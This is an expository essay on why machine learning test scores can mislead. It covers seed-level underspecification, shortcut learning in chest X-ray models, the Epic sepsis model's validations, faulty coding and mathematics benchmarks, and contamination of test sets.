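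In one medical imaging experiment, ten models that differed only in their random seed were trained to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Their scores were similar on ordinary held-out photographs but varied more on photographs from a type of camera not used in the training data. In another experiment, models for diagnosing skin conditions varied in accuracy on particular skin types.

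D'Amour and colleagues also tested 50 copies of ResNet-50, a general image classifier, using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies averaged 75.9% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. When the test images were heavily pixelated, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. With that spread, the best and worst of 50 copies would typically be about 11 points apart, even though their ordinary scores gave almost no reason to prefer any of them.

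Other stress tests showed much less difference between copies. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions and places, average accuracy fell to about 26%, but the standard deviation was just 0.2 points, so the choice of seed barely affected it. Even so, two of the copies gave different answers on about half of the ObjectNet images, compared with about a quarter of the ImageNet images that showed the same kinds of object.

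Disagreement between copies can reveal errors without any reference answers, as can a changed answer to a brightened X-ray. Disagreement on half the ObjectNet images implies an average error rate of at least 25%, and the real rate was about 74%. A hospital could run several copies of a tool on its own unlabelled X-rays and treat frequent disagreement as a reason to stop, but agreement wouldn't show that the tool is reliable, since all the copies might rely on the marker.

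Seeds also complicate claims that one method is better than another. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, collected results from medical imaging studies in which the standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.2 to 2.4 points. For one type of task, outlining organs or tumours, they add this variation to the usual squared standard error of the difference between methods *A* and *B*:

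SE² + δ*A*² + δ*B*²

Here δ is the standard deviation between seeds for each method. A larger test set reduces SE but not δ. If δ is 1 point for both methods, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of at least 1.4 points, even with unlimited test images. A 1-point lead from a single run of each method is then weak evidence that the leading method is better. In their simulations, Sanchez and colleagues found that leads generally had to exceed 3 points. They warn that their estimates come from datasets with only a few hundred images, and they expect seeds to matter less for average scores on larger datasets.

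### Ties and rewards

All 50 copies of ResNet-50 lost about 50 points on ObjectNet, so the drop wasn't due to an unlucky seed. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failures, in which doing well on the training distribution conflicts with doing well in use.

Suppose that in the marker example the lung rule is now right on only 90% of the first hospital's images, while the marker rule is still right on 95%. Training that reduces average error will favour the marker rule, and so will a developer who keeps whichever model scores higher. Training with a hundred different seeds could produce a hundred models that rely on the marker. The test score is then misleading, because the marker rule scores higher but the lung rule works better at the second hospital.

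Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by the tests they pass. Some rules fit the training data but fail on held-out data, which is ordinary overfitting. Others, which they call shortcuts, also work on held-out data but fail on data that differ systematically from it. The intended rule works on all three kinds of data.

In one toy example, a network has to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could use shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and all three rules work on held-out images made in the same way. A simple network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when researchers moved the shapes.

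Changing the seed may not reveal the problem in this example. Shape and location work equally well on the data, but the network's design can make it favour the same one every time. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns in every part of an image, could not have relied on location. Performance that varies between seeds therefore shows that the pipeline is underspecified, but if every seed fails in the same way, either the shortcut raises the score or something in the design favours it.

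Developers can often separate these explanations by removing the shortcut and training again. If a model trained and tested on X-rays with masked markers still scores 95%, the marker was unnecessary and masking it costs nothing on this test. If the score falls to 90%, the marker was worth 5 points at the first hospital, and the developer has to accept a lower test score to get a tool that works at the second. This requires someone to suspect the marker in the first place. (Explanations of a model's outputs can sometimes expose a shortcut that no one suspected.)

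Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't usually help. Cows tend to stand on grass, so a model trained on more ordinary photographs can still recognise many cows by the grass. Animals can show the same problem. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, until the experimenters discovered that the rats were smelling the paint.

### Tests on larger pretrained models

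These two papers from 2020 began much of the later work, but ResNet-50 is a small model by current standards. Developers now usually pretrain a large model once on a huge amount of data, then fine-tune it, or train it further, for a particular purpose. A model that has learned from so much data might rely less on accidents of one dataset. In an early test of this idea, D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, an image classifier pretrained on a much larger collection than ImageNet. The copies averaged 86.2% on ImageNet and did far better than ResNet-50 on the stress tests, but they still differed from one another. The standard deviation of their accuracy rose from 0.1 points on ImageNet to 1.9 when the contrast of the images was sharply reduced.

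Evidence on how the random seed alone affects very large models is scarce because it is so expensive to produce. *PolyPythias* (2025), by van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, is one of the bigger efforts for language models. It added 45 pretraining runs, with nine new seeds at each of five model sizes, but the largest size has only 410 million parameters. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) says that comparisons across several seeds are rare even for fine-tuning because of the cost.

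*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compared models that differed only in their pretraining seed and ended pretraining with losses within 5% of each other. After fine-tuning on the same task, their best accuracy on cases unlike the fine-tuning data ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Median accuracy on cases like the fine-tuning data was 0.89, and models that never did well on the unfamiliar cases did as well on the familiar ones as models that did. This is almost exactly what the four-premise argument predicts, though the result covers only one task.

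In the same experiment, the researchers fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models 14 times each, with the examples in a different order each time. Most of the good models and most of the bad ones stayed that way, because the important random choice had come earlier, in pretraining. A customer who bought one pretrained model from a supplier and tried 14 fine-tuning seeds could therefore see steady results and wrongly conclude that chance had little influence.

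In *Cracks in Embeddings*, Mansur, Yadav and Mishra (2026) found that changing the random seed had little effect on chest X-ray classifiers. They used pretrained encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, and trained only a small classifier on top of each. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with a disease gets a higher score than one without it. Across classifier seeds, the standard deviation of AUROC was only 0.001 to 0.014, because most of the network was fixed. This is weak evidence of reliability, since the classifiers were not very accurate overall and the experiment didn't vary the encoders' own seeds. Changes to the images had a larger effect, lowering AUROC by as much as 0.12 for one encoder.

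Seeds can affect safety as well as accuracy. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned language models on the same data with the same settings but different seeds, then scored how harmful their answers were. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model scored 0.73 for harmfulness with one seed and 0.82 with another. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case, and the seed affected only the size of the increase.

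Customers more often choose between models from different developers than between versions of one model trained with different random seeds. Equal scores are just as uninformative in this case, although it isn't underspecification in the strict sense because the models come from different pipelines. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, compared language models on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions. Pairs of models that both scored above 60% gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of the questions.

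Yang and Wang then checked whether such differences matter in use. They had eight models mark pupils' essays from a trial of a literacy programme and calculated the programme's effect from each set of marks. The effect was 0.44 with human markers and ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 with the models. All eight sets of marks showed a benefit, but a school deciding whether the programme was worth its price could reach different conclusions depending on which model marked the essays.

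A simulation shows why high accuracy gives little protection against biased estimates. Simulated annotators labelled patient notes for side effects of a drug whose true effect was 1.0 on the scale of the analysis. One annotator was 93.6% accurate but often missed side effects in patients who took the drug, which gave an estimate of 0.37. Another was 93.8% accurate but often missed them in patients who didn't take it, which gave 1.43. A third was only 85% accurate, but because its mistakes were random, its estimate of 0.62 was closer to the true effect than either of the others.

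The questions a model gets in use can also differ in format from those in the test. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) studied language models after pruning, the deletion of some of a model's weights to make it cheaper to run. Pruned models often picked the right answer to a multiple-choice question but failed to produce it when they had to write it themselves. On one dataset, the rate was 28% to 50% across three models. Customers don't usually supply a list of possible answers, so a company that checked its pruned chatbot only with multiple-choice questions could miss most of the damage.

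### When one dataset is enough

Models are sometimes used on the same kind of data they were tested on. Suppose the hospital draws 2,000 X-rays at random from the ones its emergency department took this month, has radiologists label them, and tests a finished tool on them. If the tool scores 95%, its accuracy on the department's X-rays is probably within about 1 point of that. No other dataset is necessary as long as the patients, machines and staff habits stay the same and only the average matters. Any member of *F*\* is then adequate, whether it relies on the lungs or on the marker, because the marker will continue to match the diagnosis 95% of the time.

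A factory that inspects one product with one fixed camera may come close to meeting these conditions. A hospital usually can't count on them for long, but it can repeat the test. If the technicians changed how they used the marker, a new random sample of 200 images would easily show a fall from 95% to 50%, but patients seen between the change and the new test would have received wrong flags.

The condition that only the average matters is harder for the hospital to meet, because it bought the tool to get people with pneumonia treated sooner. The marker rule flags patients who were too ill to stand for their X-ray, and staff already know those patients are very ill. It misses the people with pneumonia who walked in and whose X-rays would otherwise wait in the queue. The rule would help almost nobody, even though it would score exactly as well as the lung rule on a fresh random sample from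 the right department.

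## What happens to performance on newly collected data

The most direct way to check a score is to collect new data and run the test again. Researchers have done this with thousands of models, and accuracy usually falls, sometimes by a lot. The ranking of the models often stays the same, which is the best argument for standard datasets. But the ranking sometimes changes, and a hospital needs to know how accurate a model will be as well as which model is best.

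### New test sets made the old way

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller photographs in ten classes, by repeating the original steps as closely as they could. They took images from the same sources (for ImageNet, the photo-sharing site Flickr, with uploads from about the same period) and gave labellers the original instructions. They then tested a decade's worth of image classifiers on 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

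Every model did worse than it had on the original test. The drops ranged from about 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and from about 11 to 14 on ImageNet. These are the results for a strong and a weak model on each:

| Test | Model | Old images | New images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
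| ImageNet | Best network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

Researchers often report ImageNet results using a more lenient measure, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's five best guesses. On that measure, the best model of 2018 scored 90% on the new images, about what the best model of 2013 scored on the old ones.

To look for the cause, Recht and colleagues split the change in a model's error rate into three parts:

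L(*S*) − L(*S*′) = [L(*S*) − L(*D*)] + [L(*D*) − L(*D*′)] + [L(*D*′) − L(*S*′)]

Here L is the error rate, *S* and *S*′ are the old and new test sets, and *D* and *D*′ are the distributions they come from. The first bracket is the effect of reusing the old test set, which researchers had used to tune their models for almost ten years. The middle bracket is the effect of a real difference between the old images and the new ones. The last bracket is the effect of chance in which new images ended up in the test. With 10,000 images, that effect is about 1 percentage point at most, far too little to explain the drops.

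If reuse were to blame, the newest models should have lost the most, because their developers had the most earlier scores to learn from. In fact the later, more accurate models generally lost less. Straight lines fit the results well:

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7 (CIFAR-10)

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 (ImageNet)

By the first formula, a model with 90% accuracy on the old CIFAR-10 images gets about 79% on the new ones, and a model with 95% gets about 88%. A five-point gain on the old test therefore corresponds to a gain of more than eight points on the new one, which is hard to explain if developers had only been fitting their models to the old test. Reusing the old test might still have inflated every model's score on it by the same number of points. Checking for that would require a second test set drawn at random together with the first and then hidden for years,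 and the researchers knew of none.

The other possible cause is the images themselves. Recht and colleagues recorded the share of labellers who picked each candidate photograph as an example of its class. They used these shares to build three ImageNet test sets from the same pool, and removed incorrect images by hand. The models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original test when the average share was 93%, 3.2 points lower when it was 85%, and 11.8 points lower when it was 73%. Changing how strongly labellers had to agree therefore moved accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the spread between all the convolutional networks developed after AlexNet.

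This explanation is incomplete. The original images had an average share of 71%, so the set with 73% should have been about as hard, yet it produced the large drop shown in the table. Either the measure does not capture something that makes a photograph hard for a model, or the matching was less exact than it looks. On CIFAR-10, people did not find the new images noticeably harder.

Shirali and Hardt, in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, offer a related explanation. They rebuilt ImageNet by selecting web images using only their captions, and models trained on the original ImageNet did significantly worse on the new version. The people who selected ImageNet's photographs had looked at them, and seem to have kept the stereotypical ones. A caption contains less information than its image, so selecting by caption lets in more unusual photographs.

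### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Accuracy can fall by 11 points even when researchers try to keep everything the same, so it could fall further when a model is moved to another hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues tested this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), using 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained models on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, then measured AUROC (how often a model scores an image with pneumonia above one without it) on images held out of training.

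| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

In three of five comparisons, a model did significantly worse on images from other hospitals than on images from the hospitals that supplied its training data. The other two comparisons both used Indiana's images, only 39 of which showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the NIH model on those images runs from 0.64 to 0.81, so the data are compatible with no fall in performance and with a fall of 0.1.

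The third significant fall was in the score of the model trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images, from 0.931 on a mixture of the two (not in the table) to 0.815 at Indiana. Its score on the mixture was far better than on either hospital's images separately. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of NIH's. In the two collections together, 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the rest came from NIH, so a model can put most pairs in the right order just by recognising the hospital. A rule that used only the hospital would score 0.861 on the mixture, but it would not help at Indiana.

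A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from was right on more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal token mentioned earlier was one of its clues, but it didn't need the token. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% confidence. The third requirement in the invented hospital's contract covers only the letters and markers at the edge of the image, so a tool could meet it and still recognise the hospital from the rest of the picture.

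The problem can also arise within one hospital. Another network could distinguish Mount Sinai's portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without a single mistake, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, which the researchers discovered only when they later looked through the images.

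### Inputs, frequencies and labels

Several things changed at once between these hospitals, and they fall under the three kinds of distribution shift described earlier. Each kind does different damage and needs a different repair. The probability of an image *x* together with a label *y* can split in two ways:

*P*(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*x*) · *P*(*y* | *x*) = *P*(*y*) · *P*(*x* | *y*)

*P*(*y* | *x*) is the probability of a label given the image, and *P*(*x* | *y*) is the distribution of images among patients with a given label.

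A change in inputs alters *P*(*x*) but not *P*(*y* | *x*), so the right answer for any given image stays the same. Mount Sinai's emergency department stored its portable X-rays with the colours inverted, so that air looked white. A radiologist can find the same pneumonia in either version, but a model trained only on uninverted X-rays could produce almost any output for an inverted one. Staff can detect this kind of change without knowing any diagnoses by comparing new images with old ones. In this case, they could also correct it by inverting the colours again.

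A change in how often a condition occurs changes *P*(*y*) but not *P*(*x* | *y*). The model's detection rate, false-alarm rate and AUROC stay the same, but the share of its flags that are correct changes, as in the hospital contract example. Zech and colleagues set each model's threshold in each test to catch about 95% of pneumonia cases. The NIH model then wrongly flagged 79% of the pneumonia-free images at Mount Sinai and 82% at Indiana. But 40% of its flags were correct at Mount Sinai and only 1.2% at Indiana, because pneumonia was more than 30 times as common in Mount Sinai's images.

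If only the frequency of pneumonia has changed, multiplying the model's odds for an image by the odds of pneumonia in the new population, then dividing by the odds in the old one, corrects the prediction. An image with a correct probability of 50% at Mount Sinai should then get about 2% at Indiana.

When the relation between inputs and labels changes, *P*(*y* | *x*) changes, so the same image has a different right answer. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays from radiologists' reports recorded pneumonia whenever a report explicitly mentioned it as a possibility. The other two collections used stricter rules. A faint shadow could therefore count as pneumonia at Mount Sinai but not at NIH, and a model that receives only the image can't be right in both places. To detect this change, someone has to label the same images by both rules and compare the results, because more unlabelled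 images won't reveal it.

In practice, newly collected data usually differs in all of these ways at once. Most of Mount Sinai's images were portable X-rays of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, so their pneumonia may have looked different as well as being more common. Zech and colleagues say they can't fully determine which differences caused the drops in performance.

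### A sepsis warning in hundreds of hospitals

Unlike the pneumonia models, which were research models, the Epic Sepsis Model was a commercial product already in use at hundreds of US hospitals when outside researchers tested it. The model is part of Epic Systems' record-keeping software. Every 15 minutes, it calculates each patient's risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs.

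University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes an external validation by Karandeep Singh and colleagues. External validation means testing a finished model on data from places, times or people not used in building it. The team examined 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model, but the team measured 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged went on to have sepsis.

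Performance fell partly because the hospital changed and partly because Singh's team measured it differently. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh's team used a definition closer to the one US health authorities use, and ignored any score that came after a clinician had already acted. Singh said that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong, but his definition was closer to what a hospital needs, since an early warning is useful only if it comes before the doctors have noticed. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports another study in which the model could not tell high-risk from low-risk patients before their treatment began.

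Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in external validations, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing. Malcom writes in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses at once.

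Epic released a second version in 2022 that has narrowed the gap. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The second version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had measured itself. The first version scored 0.65 to 0.84 in the same health systems. The study used the same definition of sepsis for both versions, so an easier definition can't explain the improvement.

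Still, this is weaker evidence than it looks that a finished model now works well at new hospitals. All four health systems had fine-tuned the new version on their own past patients before switching it on, so each tested a model partly built from its own data. Wong and colleagues say they can't tell how the model would perform without fine-tuning. They also left out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because the model gives no reliable score for them. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Clinicians could also see the new alerts, which may have prompted some of the tests and antibiotics that the study used to define sepsis. That would inflate the model's measured performance, although the overall rate of sepsis didn't rise when the new version arrived.

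### Why the order of models often carries over

Defenders of standard datasets can accept all of this, because they value benchmarks for ranking models rather than for predicting accuracy. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems even calls benchmarks the only mechanism that moderates machine learning research.

The experiment with the rebuilt test sets supports the original model rankings. AlexNet, one of the older ImageNet models, came 64th on both the old and the new images. The first-placed model fell to third and the fourth rose to first, but their scores on the new images differed by no more than a tenth of a point.

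Recht and colleagues suggest a simple model of how this could happen, without claiming that it is the true explanation. Each image has a difficulty τ, and the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each classifier has a skill *s* and gets an image right with probability Φ(*s* − τ), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. The classifier's accuracy over the whole test set is then

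Φ((*s* − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

If σ is 1 and the new images are harder, raising μ from 0 to 0.5, the accuracy of a classifier with a skill of 2 falls from 92% to 86%, and that of a classifier with a skill of 1 falls from 76% to 64%. The classifiers stay in the same order and the weaker one loses more accuracy, as in the real results.

The example also shows that the argument assumes a single number describes everything relevant about a classifier. This is reasonable if all the classifiers have learned roughly the same thing, some better than others. The assumption fails for the lung rule and the marker rule, which score equally at the first hospital but can't be placed on a common scale of skill at the second.

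Similar patterns also appear on datasets that are not copies of the original test. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on ordinary held-out data with their accuracy on data from a different distribution. They plotted both on the scale that the formula above suggests, and in many cases a straight line fitted almost perfectly. For 162 models that classified satellite images, the line accounted for 98% of the variation in accuracy on images taken several years after the training images. Simple older methods fell on the same lines as neural networks. Training a model for longer, or on more data of the same kind, moved it along the same line.

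In these experiments, the models were trained on one dataset and tested on another. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, asked whether model designs would have ranked in the same order if the field had developed around a different dataset. This is a question of external validity, meaning whether a finding holds outside the conditions that produced it. They built a dataset with 1,000 classes and 1,000 images per class, like ImageNet, but with none of the same classes. They chose images by comparing web captions with dictionary definitions, and nobody checked the labels. They then trained from scratch nine well-known designs, starting with AlexNet, and gave each the same tuning budget.

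All nine models ranked in the same order on the new data as on ImageNet, and each improved on earlier designs by about the same proportion. Their accuracy was lower, at roughly 40% to 60% compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes the same pattern of large drops in accuracy with stable rankings across several alternatives to ImageNet.

This is strong evidence that ImageNet was a good guide for researchers choosing between designs. It is less relevant to the hospital, which is buying a finished model and won't retrain it from scratch on its own X-rays. Salaudeen and Hardt warn against using their result to justify treating scores as measures of what a model can do.

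### Where the order breaks down

*ImageNot* is as large and varied as ImageNet, but on smaller or more specialised datasets the pattern has exceptions, even for designs trained from scratch. *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) compares 500 randomly chosen network designs on several datasets. Those with low error rates on ImageNet also did well on a dataset of insects, but on one called Powerline the relation was reversed. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) covers datasets collected for practical purposes. Designs newer than VGG, a network from 2014, brought larger gains on only two of them, one of animal photographs from automatic cameras and one of microscope images of proteins.

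For finished models, the clearest failure in Miller and colleagues' experiments was in deciding whether a small patch of breast-cancer tissue contained tumour. The new data came from a hospital that stained and scanned its samples differently. Models that were 95% accurate on the familiar hospitals' data ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new hospital's. The spread remained when the researchers averaged each design's results over ten training runs, so underspecification from the random seed can't be the whole explanation. Altering the training images heavily to add variety reduced the spread but didn't remove it.

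The ranking of models can also reverse on new data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found several real datasets on which models that did better on familiar data tended to do worse on unfamiliar data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that wrong labels in the training data, combined with features irrelevant to the task, can be enough to cause this. Roughly, a model can fit a mislabelled image only by using some irrelevant detail of it, and that detail may go with a different label in new data.

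Zech and colleagues' X-rays provide an example. The researchers trained five models on equal numbers of NIH and Mount Sinai patients, always with pneumonia in 5% of the total, but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals. They then tested the models on held-out data from those two hospitals and on Indiana's images:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH in training | AUROC at the two hospitals | AUROC at Indiana |
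|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model scored on data from the hospitals it was trained on, and the worse it scored in Indiana. Because the Indiana data included so few pneumonia cases, those scores are uncertain by about 0.09 either way, so their exact order could be partly due to chance. The drops from the first column to the second are too large to be explained by chance, except in the last row, where the two scores are nearly equal.

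Model rankings seem to carry over to new data when the higher-ranked models are better at the intended task, but not when some of them lead because they rely on a shortcut, as in the marker example in the previous section.

### When the best model is still not good enough

Even if the ranking of two models carries over to new data, it doesn't show whether using either one is better than using neither. The second version of the sepsis model beat the first at all four health systems, at every threshold and on every measure that Wong and colleagues used, so a hospital choosing between them should choose the second. But at a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Whether that is acceptable depends on how long a nurse takes to check a patient and what else the nurse would be doing.

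The hospital also has to choose a threshold, and it can't safely copy another hospital's. The model gives scores from 0 to 100, and the threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed more than 40% of its cases. Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to measure the model's performance on their own patients.

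Good results at many hospitals would not rule out shortcuts either, because some shortcuts exist everywhere. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and Zech and colleagues note that these tubes often appear in the NIH images labelled as showing a collapsed lung. A model could learn to rely on the tube. Since hospitals everywhere use chest tubes, the model might do well in repeated external validations but miss emergency department patients whose collapsed lungs haven't been treated yet.

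## When the dataset is faulty, already seen or recognised as a test

A test score can mislead even if the cases a system meets in use are exactly like the test cases. The answer key may contain mistakes, or the model may have seen the questions in training. The test may measure something other than the ability it is named after. A capable language model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Running the test again won't expose any of these problems, because the score will be about the same.

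### Mistakes in the answer key

Suppose the pneumonia tool is right on 95% of images but the reference labels are wrong on 4% of them, and the two kinds of mistake are independent. The tool agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong, so it scores

0.95 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.04 = 91.4%

If 4% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model would score 96%, and a model that reproduced every labelling mistake would score 100%. A model can learn to reproduce mistakes that follow a pattern. One trained on Mount Sinai's labels, for example, could learn to count every possible pneumonia as pneumonia. Wrong labels matter most when scores are high, because any model that scores 98% must have matched at least half of the wrong labels.

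Coding benchmarks have automatic graders instead of answer keys. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code as it was before the repair, and must write its own repair. The grader runs tests that the model can't see. Some fail on the old code and should now pass, and the others check that everything else still works. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure for new models.

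Two years later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that many of the 500 tasks were still faulty. In some, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a working repair failed unless the model happened to choose that name. In other tasks, the tests covered problems that the description left out.

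OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. It later audited that one too and withdrew the recommendation, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains. Epoch AI, a research institute, corrected its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in the same year. The three reviews chose their items differently:

| Benchmark | Items reviewed | Faulty items |
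|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | The 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs | About 82 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (731 public tasks) | The 286 tasks that an automated filter flagged | 200 according to AI agents supervised by a researcher, 249 according to engineers |
| FrontierMath (350 problems) | The whole benchmark, first with AI assistance and then by people | 147 |

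The 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified are 59.4% of those reviewed, but that rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed. The 82 tasks are still 16% of the benchmark's 500, so if they could be passed only by luck, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. The audit was better suited to finding graders that made scores too low than graders that made them too high, because a grader that accepts broken code makes a task look easy, and OpenAI would rarely have chosen such a task for review.

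The figures for SWE-Bench Pro suggest that both happen. The best pass rate was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken, which leaves 482 sound ones, so at least 105 of the passes were on broken tasks. Some of these passes probably came from lenient graders, the fault the engineers most often named for 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. Even if the model passed all 69, there are at least 36 other broken tasks on which it must have guessed, inferred or remembered something that the description got wrong or left out.

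OpenAI's own models compete on these benchmarks, so an outside check is useful. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong about one person's audit of the entire set, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. This is compatible with OpenAI's estimate that about 30% are broken, since a task with a lenient grader is broken but solvable.

FrontierMath shows how much an estimate of the error rate can depend on the reviewers. Expert mathematicians had reviewed each problem, and Epoch AI's *The Benchmark* reported that second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of problems after the 2026 review, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed. Human reviewers probably missed small but fatal errors in problems that can take a specialist days to solve. The selection of problems is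 unlikely to explain the difference, because the earlier sample was random. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board after the correction but the rankings stayed similar, so the faulty version had ranked the models fairly well while understating how much of this mathematics they could do.

When answers are free text, another language model often marks them. On a cleaned-up set of 4,181 olympiad-style mathematics problems, switching between two such markers, one of them specialised, changed the ranking of five leading models. When people checked cases where the two markers disagreed, they found the specialised one wrong in 96% of them.

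### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination means that test questions or their answers were in the training data. A broken task can reveal contamination, because a model that has memorised the original repair may pass where a good programmer would fail. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the grader required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the correct detail that this parameter was introduced in version 4.1 of the software.

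OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task, with up to 15 attempts to get each model to reveal what it remembered. All three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its identification number. GPT-5 could see the answers and might have revealed them, so another model checked for that. The experiment is good evidence that these models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't measure how much that raised their scores.

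Fresh questions can measure it. Suppose a model would solve a share *a* of the questions by working them out, and has memorised the answers to a share *c* of them, chosen without regard to difficulty. It scores *c* + (1 − *c*)*a* on the old test and *a* on new questions of equal difficulty, so the gap is

*c*(1 − *a*)

If the old and new questions are equally hard and a model answers every memorised question correctly, a model that scores 70% on the old questions and 60% on the new ones has memorised about a quarter of the old test. But if the model could already solve 95% of the questions, memorising half the test would raise its score by only 2.5 points. A small gap between the two scores is therefore weak evidence against contamination when the model is strong.

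Researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, used this method in 2024. They had people write more than 1,000 new questions, called GSM1k, to match GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Some families of models scored up to 8 points lower on the new questions, but many leading models showed little sign of a drop. In the same year, researchers at Apple created GSM-Symbolic by turning GSM8K questions into templates with interchangeable names and numbers, which is cheaper than writing new questions. Changing only the numbers lowered the accuracy of every model they tested, but this drop is harder to interpret because new numbers can also make the arithmetic harder.

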